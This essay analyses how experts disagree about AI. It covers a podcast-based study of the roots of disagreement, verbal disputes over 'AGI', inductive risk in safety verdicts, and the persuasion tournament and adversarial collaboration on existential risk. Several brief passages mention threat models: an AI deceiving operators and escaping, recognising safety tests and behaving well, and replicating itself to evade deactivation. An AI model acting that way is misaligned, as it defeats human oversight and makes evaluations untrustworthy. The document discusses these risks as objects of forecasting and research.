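On existential risk, causal claims and forecasts make up two thirds of the roots of disagreement. Several optimists argued that AI will lack the drives for survival and dominance that evolution gave humans, because people design it. Pessimists expected very capable systems to develop aims that nobody intended and to escape human control. On jobs, nearly half the roots are forecasts. Optimists expected AI to create new work, as earlier technologies had, while some pessimists thought this pattern would end because AI can do mental work too.

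Values and definitions seem to matter more in the debate about relationships, where together they make up 40% of the roots, compared with 15% on existential risk and 7% on jobs. But this debate had only 36 optimistic and 29 pessimistic conclusions, and neither values nor definitions differ significantly from their base rates. Causal claims are still the most common type. One pair of conclusions illustrates a dispute about values. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the companion app Replika, said that 80% of conversations with it made users feel better immediately. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman did not question that figure but thought real human contact was preferable. A larger survey of Replika's users would probably not change his mind.

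The low figures for facts show that speakers rarely disputed the facts they mentioned, but speakers might still disagree about many facts that never came up. They often support an argument with facts they expect everyone to accept, such as Yampolskiy's remark that a perpetual motion machine is impossible. The base rate is calculated as if such a premise were as likely to be disputed as any other.

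### Altman and Dalio on jobs

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and the investor Ray Dalio appeared in different episodes and were not answering each other. Dalio spoke about automation in general. Both expected many jobs to disappear, so they did not disagree about that. Altman repeated the point in August 2025. According to *Sam Altman says Gen Z are the 'luckiest' kids in history* (Lichtenberg, 2025), he said that some classes of jobs would go away completely, although he would feel extremely lucky to be graduating then.

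The models extracted six premises from Altman's interview:

- Every technological revolution eliminates some jobs, improves others and creates new ones.
- AI will make many jobs go away.
- It will make many other jobs better, more enjoyable and better paid.
- It will create jobs that are hard to imagine today.
- Moving people from worse jobs to better ones, and making work a form of creative fulfilment, is desirable.
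- Society and individuals will become much richer.

He concluded that the change would lead to a better and richer society and was no cause for concern.

Dalio's chain has nine premises, of which he stated the first six:

- Automation puts people out of work.
- It widens gaps in wealth and opportunity.
- It leads to polarisation, disenfranchisement and unequal education.
- It is beneficial on average.
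- It will accelerate.
- Computers can probably do any mental work better than people, apart from inventing.
- Polarisation, disenfranchisement and unequal education are serious harms that threaten social stability (implicit).
- A change that harms many people calls for an emergency response even if it benefits the average person (implicit).
- The harm will not go away without deliberate policy (implicit).

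He concluded that governments should treat the effects of automation as an emergency and make a serious plan. Truong and colleagues report four disagreements between the two, all of them root disagreements.

| Disputed question | Type | Altman's premise | Dalio's premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will people share the gains widely? | Causal | Society and individuals will become much richer | Automation widens gaps in wealth and opportunity |
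| Will the job market recover by itself? | Causal | AI will create new jobs | The harm will not go away without deliberate policy |
| Is the change good on balance? | Evaluative | Moving people to better jobs is desirable | Polarisation and the other harms threaten social stability |
| Does it call for urgent action? | Evaluative | Moving people to better jobs is desirable | Harm to many calls for an emergency response, even if the average person benefits |

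Truong and colleagues present this pair as a rare case in which the speakers disagree as much about values as about how the economy works. Evaluations account for only 6.7% of roots in the debate about jobs.

The premises support that reading less than the table suggests. Everyone could become richer while the gap between rich and poor widened, so the two premises in the first row are compatible. They conflict only if Altman meant that people would share the gains widely, which the models inferred. In the third row, a person could easily both want better jobs and fear polarisation. The models supplied Dalio's premises in the last three rows. He may well hold them, because his conclusion needs something similar, but he didn't state them.

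It is also unclear whether the two evaluative disagreements are roots. If Altman and Dalio agreed that the gains would be shared and that displaced workers would soon find good jobs, they might also agree on whether the change was an emergency. A panel could test this by asking both men to suppose that AI makes the average person 20% richer but leaves one worker in ten permanently poorer, and then asking whether that would be an emergency. If they gave the same answer, their dispute would be about what AI will do to the economy, and comparisons of wages and re-employment in places with different policies could narrow it. If they gave different answers, those studies would still be useful, but part of the dispute would remain for governments to decide.

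### How far to trust the method

Guests on one podcast are not a representative sample of experts. They include investors, neuroscientists and writers as well as AI researchers, and they spoke over eight years in which AI changed greatly. Truong and colleagues chose them partly because they influence public opinion. A panel could reasonably use the results as a guide to how prominent people argue about AI, but its own members may disagree about other things.

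The choice of topics also matters. The models sorted the conclusions into 107 topics, and the team compared opposing arguments on only three. The other topics include surveillance, autonomous weapons, and bias and discrimination, where values could play a larger part. Hardly anyone in the debate on existential risk wants humanity to die out, so the study was unlikely to find disagreement over the final goal there. Speakers might still disagree about, for example, how much risk of extinction is acceptable in exchange for faster medical progress.

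A more serious difficulty is that people often leave their values unsaid. Truong and colleagues reply that the models recovered unstated premises, and that 42.5% of the evaluative premises they found were implicit. They add that an independent project, in which opposing experts worked together for months, also traced disagreements about AI risk to causal beliefs and forecasts. This second reply is stronger, because models fill a gap with a value that would make the argument work, and the speaker may hold a different value that would work equally well.

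On existential risk, the finding that values matter little also depends heavily on separating root disagreements from derivative ones. Evaluations made up 16.0% of all disagreements, almost exactly the base rate of 16.6%, and their share fell to 11.1% only when the models left out derivative disagreements. The conclusion about values on this topic therefore depends on which disagreements are counted, although Truong and colleagues write that their conclusions are the same whether they count roots or all disagreements. The models may have been right, because people who expect a catastrophe will also judge AI more harshly. But this was not an easy judgement, since DeepSeek and Claude both matched the final classification for only 72.5% of disagreements on existential risk.

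The models also had trouble locating conflicts. The two found the same conflict in about 70 to 74% of cases, depending on the topic, and agreed on the exact premises in 55 to 60%. When they found the same conflict, they classified it the same way about 85% of the time. Agreement between models is limited evidence, because they can share a bias. In earlier research, Koçak and Puranam found that language models could diagnose the source of a conflict nearly as well as people, but tended to attribute conflicts to differences in causal beliefs too often. The new study used more recent models, but in all three debates causal claims still make up a larger share of the roots than their base rate, as they would with such a bias.

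Two doctoral students checked part of the work by extracting conclusions and premises from 30 of the summaries themselves, then reviewing the models' versions. In the first check, in November 2025, at least one student was only partly satisfied with 11 of 109 reasoning chains. After the team improved the system, both students fully accepted 196 of 200 chains and found no invented content. This is good evidence that the models can turn a summary into premises, but the second check reused the same 30 summaries. Models had written those summaries, and the students did not compare them with the interviews. They also did not check which conclusions conflicted, what type each disagreement was, or which disagreements were roots.

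The five types do not fit every dispute neatly either. The investor Marc Andreessen argued that claims about AI destroying humanity cannot be tested, while the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky described how a system might deceive its operators and escape. The models classified this as a disagreement about facts. But the two men also disagree about what counts as evidence, and Truong and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme does not separate such disputes from factual ones. How much evidence a claim needs can also depend on which mistake people most want to avoid, a problem philosophers call inductive risk.

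An expert body can avoid several of these problems because its members are available to answer questions. It could use models to draft the lists of premises and then ask each member to correct their own list, especially the premises marked as implicit. Members could also say which disagreements would disappear if they settled another. This would take too long for thousands of pairs, but a panel usually has only a few disputes that matter to its conclusions.

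### Disputes about words

Members of a panel may also find that they are having a *verbal dispute*, in which people agree on the relevant facts and disagree only about the language that describes them. *Verbal Disputes* (2011), by the philosopher David Chalmers, takes its first example from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel moves round the trunk, always keeping the tree between them. Does the man go round the squirrel? He does if "going round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then to one side, behind it and on the other side. The parties can settle the dispute by separating these two meanings.

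Chalmers proposes a test for verbal disputes that works even when people cannot define their terms. The parties stop using the disputed word and its synonyms, and try to state something they still disagree about. The new disagreement has to be part of the old one, so that settling it either way would also settle the original question. If the new statement contains another doubtful word, they ban that one too and try again. If they find such a disagreement, the dispute was not merely about words, and they now have a clearer version of it; otherwise, it was probably verbal.

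The test has an exception. Suppose a language had only one moral word, "good". If two of its speakers stopped using the word, they could no longer state a moral disagreement, although they might still have one. Chalmers thinks such cases are rare in a language as rich as English.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually refers to AI that can match people across a wide range of tasks, but people disagree about how wide the range must be and how independently the system must work. Suppose Anna tells a panel that AGI has arrived and Ben says it has not. The chair asks them to describe what they mean without using "AGI", "general intelligence" or "human-level AI". Anna means a system that can do most of a skilled professional's computer-based tasks when someone sets each task and checks the result. Ben means a system that can do the professional's whole job for a year without supervision.

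The panel can call the first description AGI-1 and the second AGI-2, then ask both sides whether today's best systems meet each one. If both agree that the systems meet the first but not the second, they were disagreeing only about what "AGI" means. The panel should report what the systems can and cannot do, and need not say whether AGI exists yet.

Ben might instead doubt that current systems can do most of the tasks even with someone checking them. Anna and Ben would then have a factual dispute, and the panel could ask for a trial on a fair sample of professional work. They may also discover a disagreement that the word "AGI" had hidden. Anna may expect systems to go from AGI-1 to AGI-2 within two years, while Ben expects this to take twenty. Settling that forecast would not change either person's mind about whether AGI is here today, so it was not part of the original dispute. But the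 forecast would matter far more than that dispute to a government planning for changes in employment.

Sometimes the meaning of a word has practical consequences. Chalmers points out that laws and contracts can depend on what counts as murder or marriage. If a contract gave an investor access to a company's models only until the company achieved AGI, the two sides could not drop the word, because a lot of money might depend on it. A court would have to decide what the contract meant. An expert panel could help by describing the company's systems, but it would not need to adopt the contract's definition in its own report.

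*(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited* warns that calling a philosophical dispute a mere matter of words carries a heavy burden of proof, because it accuses careful people of arguing about nothing. The same caution makes sense on a scientific panel. Anna and Ben should carry out the test themselves, and the chair should call their dispute verbal only if both accept that they disagree only about words.

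The test would also be useful in the podcast study. "AGI has arrived" and "AGI has not arrived" contradict each other as worded, so a model checking whether one person could hold both conclusions might well record a real disagreement, even if the speakers only define AGI differently. Speakers rarely state their definitions, and definitions made up only a small share of the premises on existential risk and jobs. Some disagreements that the models classified as factual or causal may therefore have been partly verbal.

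### The explanation in the interim report

Bengio wrote in his foreword to the interim report of May 2024 that dissecting differences between experts would help governments make informed policy. The contributors discussed how likely AI was to disrupt labour markets on a large scale, enable hacking or biological attacks, or escape society's control. They wrote that differing views on these risks often came from different expectations about what society would do to limit them, how well those measures would work, and how fast AI would advance.

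In the podcast study's terms, the first and third of these are forecasts and the second is a causal claim. The two accounts therefore largely agree, although one comes from experts describing their own field and the other from models analysing interviews. But the interim report's diagnosis gives no figures and covers only disagreements about how likely the risks are. Values would play a larger part in disagreements about which risks a society should accept.

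The emphasis on society's response has a practical consequence for anyone who asks experts how likely a disaster is. Suppose that two experts both put the chance of a major AI-enabled attack within five years at 20% without new safeguards and 2% with them. The first is 90% sure that governments will require the safeguards, and the second only 30% sure. Their overall estimates are then very different:

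First expert: 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%

Second expert: 0.3 × 2% + 0.7 × 20% = 14.6%

The two experts agree about the technology and about the safeguards, and disagree only about governments. If a panel published only their totals, readers would think the second expert considered the technology almost four times as dangerous as the first did. A panel should therefore ask for separate estimates with and without safeguards. A government could also use those estimates to see how much it could reduce the risk by acting, which neither total shows.

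## When facts and values cannot be cleanly separated

Even after a panel has separated what its members expect of the technology from what they expect of governments, it may not be able to divide the remaining work cleanly between experts, who report the facts, and governments, who decide what is good, acceptable or worth paying for.

Expert bodies on AI depend on a division of labour in which they establish the facts and others make the value judgments. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has to inform policy without prescribing it, describes its mandate as strictly scientific and non-political. Nobody elected its members, so if they built their own moral views into their findings, they would be making decisions that belong to others. Governments with very different values can also accept the same report more easily if doing so does not commit them to one another's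 values.

Philosophers call the matching standard for scientists the value-free ideal. Dressel, in *Inductive risk*, defines it as the rule that scientists should, as much as possible, avoid significant "non-epistemic" value judgements when they make genuinely scientific choices. Non-epistemic values are moral, political or social, unlike accuracy and consistency. The ideal allows scientists to care about their subject, and allows non-epistemic values to guide what they study and what governments do with the results. It excludes these values only from the step where scientists decide whether the evidence supports a claim. According to Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, philosophers set this step apart to hold science above the cultural conflicts of the 1930s and 1940s.

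### The argument from inductive risk

Evidence never proves a scientific claim completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. The risk of being wrong is called *inductive risk*. In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Richard Rudner argued that how much evidence is enough depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would want to be very sure that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, but less sure that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. He also wondered how high a probability the Manhattan Project physicists had required that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever framed the question that way.

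The same choice occurs in ordinary statistics. A researcher who tests for an effect at the 5% level accepts a 5% chance of reporting an effect if none exists. A stricter level produces fewer false alarms but, with the same data, more missed effects. Researchers can calculate how the two errors trade off, but they can't settle which error matters more by calculation.

Heather Douglas extended the argument in 2000 to choices that scientists make long before they reach a conclusion. Her example was research on whether dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants, cause cancer. The scientists had to choose a significance level, agree on how to read ambiguous data, and decide whether to assume a dose below which dioxins do no harm. An error would either lead regulators to shut down useful industries for nothing or leave people exposed to a dangerous substance.

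People who test AI systems make similar choices. A team testing whether a model can help a novice produce a pathogen has to decide how many attempts to give the model, how much help counts as meaningful, and whether a refusal shows that the model lacks the knowledge. The more easily a model can count as dangerous under these rules, the more false alarms the test produces and the fewer dangerous models it misses. The companies that added safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out such help had, in effect, decided that missing a dangerous model would be worse than a false alarm. Another company with the same results could have required proof of danger before adding safeguards, and released its model without them.

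### Reporting probabilities instead of verdicts

Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists do not have to accept or reject claims. They can report how probable a claim is and leave others to decide whether that is enough to act on. This helps an expert body because its readers face different risks. A hospital and a games studio may use the same model, but the studio could tolerate an error rate that would be unacceptable in the hospital. A panel that called the model accurate enough would give at least one of them poor advice.

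Rudner had already answered this objection in his original paper. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 30% is accepting the claim that the probability is 30%, and must decide whether the evidence for that claim is strong enough. This argument is not entirely convincing for individuals, because people can express how strongly they believe something without first accepting a second claim about their belief. It is stronger for an expert body, whose members must decide which studies to include, how to combine them and when to stop checking before they can publish a number. In 2009 Douglas added that anyone who dismisses the remaining doubt about an estimate as unimportant is judging that an error there would do little damage.

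The format advisers must report in can also require a value judgement. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, revives Rudner's conclusion partly by generalising his assumption about how scientists report. For example, if a ministry asks for a risk rating of low, medium or high, an adviser whose estimate falls on a boundary has to round it up or down. The evidence does not favour either, so the choice may depend on which mistake the adviser thinks is worse.

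Gregor Betz, another philosopher, defended the value-free ideal in 2013. He accepts that choosing between unhedged claims under uncertainty can require value judgements, but denies that advisers need to make such claims. They can give a range, report the results of several models, say what follows if a stated assumption is true, or say only that an outcome is possible. If they hedge enough, he argues, their findings become as certain as the fact that coal burns, and governments can apply their own attitudes to risk. His example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments and has its authors match the wording of each finding to how much they know.

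To be certain of a finding, however, a panel may have to make it too vague to be useful. "AI may change the number of jobs by 2035" is about as certain as "coal burns", but it would not help a minister plan. If the panel gives a narrower range, it again has to decide how much risk of error to accept. Still, a panel that reports a 20 to 40% chance of danger makes a much smaller value judgement than one that declares a system unsafe. It judges that its range is wide enough, but leaves the minister to decide what chance of danger is acceptable. This satisfies the value-free ideal as Dressel words it, which requires scientists to avoid value judgements only as far as they can.

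*Technocratic legitimacy and the value-free ideal* (2023) raises the more practical objection that scientists can nearly always make a reasonable technical case for another method or more data, so a group that dislikes a policy can usually find a qualified expert to dispute the science behind it. If everyone pretends that only facts are at stake, an AI company could spend years questioning how evaluators tested its model without arguing openly about how much risk the public should bear.

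### The same estimate and opposite verdicts

Suppose an expert has to call an AI system either safe or unsafe. Calling a harmless system unsafe is a false alarm, and calling a dangerous system safe is a miss. Let *p* be the probability that the system is dangerous, *F* the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a miss, each compared with the correct verdict. The expected costs are:

Calling it safe: *p* × *M*

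Calling it unsafe: (1 − *p*) × *F*

The expert should call the system unsafe if that has the lower expected cost, which is true when:

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

The right-hand side is the expert's threshold. Suppose Carla and David both put the probability of danger at 30%. Carla thinks a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, so her threshold is 1 / (1 + 9) = 10%. David thinks the two errors are equally bad, so his is 1 / (1 + 1) = 50%. So Carla calls the system unsafe and David calls it safe.

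If a false alarm counts as a loss of 1, Carla's expected loss is 2.7 if she calls the system safe and 0.7 if she calls it unsafe. David's expected losses are 0.3 and 0.7. Carla therefore calls it unsafe and David calls it safe, each correctly by their own standards, although they agree completely about the system. Someone who saw only their verdicts would probably ask for more tests, but these would make the verdicts agree only if they moved the shared estimate of the probability that the system is unsafe below 10% or above 50%.

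A panel can avoid choosing between Carla's and David's weights by reporting the weight at which the verdict changes, which is (1 − *p*) / *p*.

| Probability that the system is dangerous | Call it unsafe if a miss is more than this many times as bad as a false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1% | 99 |
| 5% | 19 |
| 10% | 9 |
| 30% | 2.3 |
| 50% | 1 |

If the probability is 30%, a minister does not need to know whether a miss is five or fifty times as bad as a false alarm, because the verdict is the same. If the panel can say only that the probability is between 20% and 40%, the ratio of harms at which the verdict changes could be anywhere from 1.5 to 4.

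The weights may conceal disagreements about facts. Carla may care more than David about each victim, or she may expect more victims. The number of victims is a forecast, one of the five types of premise, and a panel should ask about it separately. The formula allows only two verdicts, although a developer could release a system to a few customers first. It also adds up harms to different people. A false alarm might hurt patients who have to wait for a useful tool, while a miss might hurt people who never agreed to take any risk. Whether a gain for one group can make up for a loss to another is a moral question.

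AI developers currently set many of these thresholds themselves. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI observes that leading companies restrict models that exceed risk thresholds they set internally, without standard tests or outside verification. A company bears much of the harm from a false alarm, because it loses sales, while the public bears much of the harm from a miss. The company therefore has a reason to tolerate more danger than the public would, although fear of lawsuits or scandal may make it more careful.

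### Words that describe and evaluate at once

Some words both describe a thing and judge it. Philosophers call the ideas behind them *thick concepts*. *Cartography of pathways* (Edenhofer and Kowarsch, 2015) identifies several in environmental assessments, including "risk", "vulnerability", "efficiency" and "development". The reports on AI contain others.

The UN Panel uses the word "harm" when it discusses people who turn to chatbots for mental health support, and it cites studies that found harmful responses in 9% of interactions. Almost everyone would call a reply that encourages suicide harmful. A reply that supports a user's decision to break off contact with her parents is harder to classify, and people with different views of family duty might disagree. The 9% figure depends partly on how the researchers judged such cases.

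"Safe" has to mean that a risk is acceptable, because no useful system is risk-free. The Panel makes a factual claim when it states that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, will obey their instructions. But whether an agent is safe enough to make bank payments depends on how often it fails, how much customers lose when it does, and how much loss they should have to accept.

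"Flourishing" is the least precise of the three. The Panel uses it in the title of a section about languages, children, companion chatbots and mental health, but doesn't define it there. The Panel also lists AI's effects on "cultural and human flourishing and autonomy" among its evidence gaps. One researcher might measure how satisfied people are with their lives, another how well they think for themselves, and a third whether their language and traditions survive. If these researchers applied the test for verbal disputes and stopped using the word, they might find that they disagree about what makes a life good.

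Defining a term may only partly separate facts from values. The Panel defines "good jobs" as those with fair compensation, worker autonomy and a reliable path to social dignity. Researchers can ask workers how much control they have over their day, but must still decide what pay is fair and what dignity requires.

Expert bodies should not try to remove every value-laden word, such as "harm". Avoiding that word when describing a teenager's death after conversations with a chatbot would not make a report more objective, because hardly anyone disputes that the death is a harm. Where readers could reasonably disagree, the writers should say exactly what the researchers counted and who decided what to count.

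### Topics and outcome measures

Values also affect what a report covers. The UN Panel writes that it focuses on some of the most pressing opportunities and risks, and calling them "pressing" is a judgement about importance as well as timing. Bengio and colleagues concentrate on emerging risks, including some that are uncertain but could be severe. A body that cared most about the number of people already affected might have chosen differently.

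Defenders of the value-free ideal allow values to guide the choice of questions. Rudner, who rejected that ideal, did not base his argument on this choice, because choosing a problem comes before the scientific work on it. That reasoning is fair for a laboratory, but an expert body's choice of topics is part of its advice, because ministers may assume that the subjects with the most pages matter most.

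Once a topic is on the list, someone has to decide which outcome to measure. The UN Panel describes a 2025 experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye. Compared with students who had no AI, those with a standard chatbot did 48% better in mathematics practice, and those with a tutoring system that gave guided hints did 127% better. In a later assessment, however, the students who had relied on the standard chatbot underperformed. A ministry that looked only at practice scores would have considered the chatbot a success. The later assessment is the better measure if schools exist to produce lasting knowledge. Most people believe they do, but the experiment cannot test that belief.

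Even "accuracy" can contain a judgement about errors. The Panel reports that an AI health assistant was 93% accurate in first-line triage, compared with 85% for a similar foreign product. If accuracy means the share of correct decisions, sending a healthy person to hospital counts the same as sending a seriously ill person home, which is how David weighs errors. Among 1,000 patients, a system that is 93% accurate makes 70 mistakes, and all of them could be missed illnesses. A system that is 85% accurate makes 150 mistakes, but perhaps only 20 are missed illnesses, so Carla would prefer the less accurate system. An expert body can easily address this by reporting the two kinds of error separately.

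The Panel also recommends judging AI's effects on work by tasks, new work and job quality, rather than simple displacement. It notes that roughly 60% of US employment in 2018 was in jobs that had not existed in 1940. This is good evidence that economies can create new work, but it does not show what happened to the people who lost the old jobs. Someone who cares most about those people would want displacement to remain one of the main measures.

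### What an expert body can publish

The simplest response is for experts to publish probabilities and leave the decision to governments. This works well when they have enough evidence for a reasonable estimate and the reader knows how to use one. It does not help with words such as "flourishing", because experts cannot estimate the probability of an outcome that nobody has defined.

When a panel has to give a verdict, such as whether a system has passed a regulator's safety test, it can publish its threshold and the reasons for it. It might write, "We call a system unsafe if the chance of serious harm exceeds 10%, because we treat a miss as nine times as bad as a false alarm." A reader who thinks the two errors are equally bad can then replace nine with one and reach their own conclusion. However, forty experts from different countries may not agree on how much worse a miss is, and governments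 may think that choosing the number is their job.

The experts can avoid endorsing a weight by making their advice conditional. Carrier (2021), in *What Does Good Science-Based Advice to Politics Look Like?*, proposes that advisers identify social values as separate premises, without endorsing them, and offer several sets of policies for different goals. The UN Panel could have used this method when it wrote that companies need legal incentives to develop safer systems, since evidence alone cannot show that a law is needed. In a conditional version, the Panel would state which harms the law should reduce, what it would cost, and why voluntary measures would be unlikely to achieve the same result. A government that objected to the cost could still accept the finding.

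Edenhofer and Kowarsch go further and think that evidence can change people's goals as well as their choice of policies. They reject the idea that politicians can set goals first and then ask neutral experts how to reach them. Suppose a government taxes carbon and subsidises renewable energy to keep global warming below 2°C at the lowest cost. Farmers might then grow far more crops for fuel. Clearing land for these crops could release greenhouse gases, and food prices could rise. The government would have to add food security to its goals, and might even reconsider the 2°C limit.

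Edenhofer and Kowarsch want researchers to act as mapmakers. In their model, researchers and the people affected first agree on what the problem is, or set out the competing views of it. The researchers then explore several pathways, each combining goals with policies, and describe the intended results and side effects. Governments choose after a public debate, and researchers later study what the policies did. In 2014, the IPCC's working group on reducing emissions compared several levels of ambition instead of recommending one. Edenhofer co-chaired that group, so he was partly describing his own work. He and Kowarsch write that the model guided the group's work only to some extent and needs further testing.

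The table applies the method to children's use of chatbots. The side effects it lists for a ban come from the UN Panel, and the other entries are illustrations that researchers would have to check.

| Pathway | Main goal | Possible benefit | Side effects to study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban generative AI for minors | Protect children | Fewer harmful conversations, if children cannot evade the ban | Children lose useful tools for education and health; adults get no protection |
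| Restrict companion features for minors and check ages | Protect children but keep educational uses | Less emotional dependence on chatbots | Adults may have to prove their age, which reduces their privacy |
| Keep access open and make companies liable for harm | Preserve access and choice | Companies have a reason to make chatbots safer for all ages | Compensation comes only after the harm; small companies may withdraw |

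Privacy was not one of the original goals, just as food security was not in the climate example. A parent who supported age checks might change her mind when she learned that she would have to show identification too, while another might decide that the loss of privacy was worth it. Research cannot settle which of them is right, but both would better understand what their choice involved.

The people who select the pathways have considerable influence. Edenhofer and Kowarsch quote the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, who called the definition of the alternatives "the supreme instrument of power", and they want policymakers and other affected groups to help select the pathways. In AI, these groups would include companies with a lot of money at stake, so an expert body would need to publish who proposed each pathway and which ones it left out. The work is also slow and depends on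 studies that may not exist, and some governments do not want researchers to evaluate their policies. Even a good map does not settle how to weigh privacy against protection, which Edenhofer and Kowarsch leave to fair democratic procedures.

An expert body could not do all this for every subject in an annual report. The UN Panel could try it in one of its planned briefs, on AI and child safety, because covering a single subject would be manageable.

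## Testing whether evidence would bring the sides together

Experts who disagree about a forecast or a causal claim often expect more research to settle the disagreement. A panel can test that expectation before anyone pays for the research. It first asks the experts to name a *crux*, a question whose answer would change their view of the main question. Each expert then estimates how likely each answer is and what they would believe about the main question after learning it. The panel can use these estimates to calculate how much the disagreement is likely to shrink.

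Researchers tested whether evidence would bring the sides together on the risk that AI will destroy humanity. They looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would narrow the disagreement, but the best one would have closed only about 5% of the gap.

### How shared evidence can widen a gap

Suppose one expert puts the probability that a danger is real at 20% and another puts it at 1%. Both then see a test result they consider ten times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. Each expert updates by dividing the probability that the danger is real by the probability that it is not, which gives the odds, and then multiplying the odds by ten.

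First expert: 20/80 × 10 = 2.5, which is a probability of about 71%

Second expert: 1/99 × 10 = 0.10, which is a probability of about 9%

Both experts have reasoned correctly and read the evidence the same way, but the gap between their estimates has grown from 19 percentage points to 62. If the result had been ten times more likely without the danger than with it, their estimates would have fallen to about 2.4% and 0.1%, only 2.3 points apart.

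The first expert's odds start about 25 times as high as the second's. If they interpret new evidence the same way, it multiplies both odds by the same number, so the ratio stays the same however much evidence they share. Their probabilities converge only when the evidence pushes both close to zero or 100%.

| How much likelier the evidence is if the danger is real | First expert | Second expert | Gap in points |
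|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth as likely | 2.4% | 0.1% | 2.3 |
| Equally likely | 20% | 1% | 19 |
| 10 times | 71% | 9% | 62 |
| 100 times | 96% | 50% | 46 |
| 1,000 times | 99.6% | 91% | 9 |

Evidence of danger must be about 400 times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not before the gap between the sides falls below the original 19 points. A panel may therefore seem more divided after the first alarming findings than before. Several weaker results can together reach the required strength. For example, three independent results, each ten times as likely if the danger is real, multiply to a factor of 1,000. Results from tests that share a flaw are not independent, so they can't be multiplied this way.

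Experts who interpret the same evidence differently may never agree. Suppose two experts both put the chance that an AI system is dangerous at 20%, and the system then passes ten independent safety tests. The first expert thinks a safe system is twice as likely as a dangerous one to pass each test, so her estimate falls to about 0.02%. The second thinks a dangerous system would recognise the tests and behave well, so he learns nothing from a pass and stays at 20%. Even a thousand more tests of the same kind would not bring them back together, but research on whether systems behave differently when they do not know they are being tested could.

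### Three figures for each crux

For each crux, a panel needs three estimates from each expert: how likely the danger is, how likely the crux is to happen, and how likely the danger would be if it did. The panel can then calculate how likely the expert should think the danger would be if the crux did not happen, because the expert's present estimate of the danger should equal the average of the estimates for the two outcomes, weighted by how likely each outcome is.

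In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues give the example of Alice, who sees a 20% chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030, and would raise her estimate to 28% if it did. If it did not, she should lower it to:

(20% − 0.35 × 28%) / 0.65 = 15.7%

The same rule limits how far resolving any crux can bring experts together. Alice cannot expect her estimate to rise or fall on average, or she should already have changed it. So if two experts consider a crux equally likely, the gap between their estimates will stay the same on average, unless the answer could reverse which of them has the higher estimate. For the gap to narrow on average, they have to disagree about how likely the crux is.

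With an ideal crux, the two sides disagree about whether something will happen but agree on what it would mean. In another of the paper's examples, Alice puts the risk of extinction at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%. Both would raise it to 90% if AI caused extremely fast economic growth by 2030, and both would put it below 1% otherwise. Alice gives such growth a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. Once they learn whether it happened, they will almost agree on the risk.

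### The persuasion tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, first looked for agreement by having people argue in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held between June and October 2022. Hadshar, who wrote about the results with the Institute, reports that the 169 participants were 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting events in many fields. The organisers rewarded both persuasive arguments and forecasts.

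Neither group persuaded the other much. The median AI expert saw a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster saw a 0.38% chance. For any AI catastrophe, including extinction, the figures were 12% and 2.13%. Yet the two groups often agreed about what AI would do in the next few years.

One of their short-term questions has since been answered. The superforecasters expected an AI to win its first gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts expected it in 2030. Google DeepMind announced a gold-medal score in July 2025. Both groups predicted too late a date, and the superforecasters missed by more, but accuracy on a mathematics question is weak evidence of who is right about extinction.

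Some readers blamed the format. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about extinction before, and that a couple of months, spent discussing a dozen other questions as well, was too little time to absorb them.

### The adversarial collaboration of 2023

The Institute answered this criticism with a smaller, more intensive study that ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. It was an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree work together to describe each other's views fairly and find out what evidence would change their minds.

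Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 "sceptics" and 11 "concerned" participants. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the risk of extinction below 1% in the tournament. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the field, and the organisers expected each of them to put the risk above 10%. Staff at the study's funder, Open Philanthropy, recommended many of them. The organisers chose the two groups to be far apart, so the gap between them does not measure disagreement among AI experts in general.

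The participants forecast whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, fewer than a million people were alive or the world economy was smaller than $1 trillion a year. They debated on a forum, and every two weeks each spoke to a member of the other group on a video call, usually with a moderator. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

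| Median estimate of existential catastrophe by 2100 | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

Part of even this small convergence came from outside events. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said the reason was how governments and the public had responded to AI. GPT-4 had come out that March, and regulators were beginning to react.

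Misunderstanding does not seem to explain why the groups continued to disagree. At the end, participants listed the three best arguments on each side, and each group's list of its opponents' arguments largely matched what the opponents had written. However, summarising an argument is a fairly easy test of understanding, and some participants still complained that the other group had misunderstood them.

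### How much each crux would help

The participants and organisers produced about 250 ideas for cruxes. The organisers turned the most promising into 33 questions on which participants spent about ten minutes each, and four on which they spent about an hour. For every question, the organisers compared each sceptic with each concerned participant, which made 121 pairs, and calculated how much closer or further apart each pair's views would be on average once they knew the answer.

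The table shows the result for the median pair. METR, then called ARC Evals, is an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. *Alignment* is the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend.

| Will this happen by 2030? | Sceptics' median probability | Concerned median probability | Expected effect on the disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group concludes that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and evade deactivation | 1% | 25% | Narrows by 5.4% |
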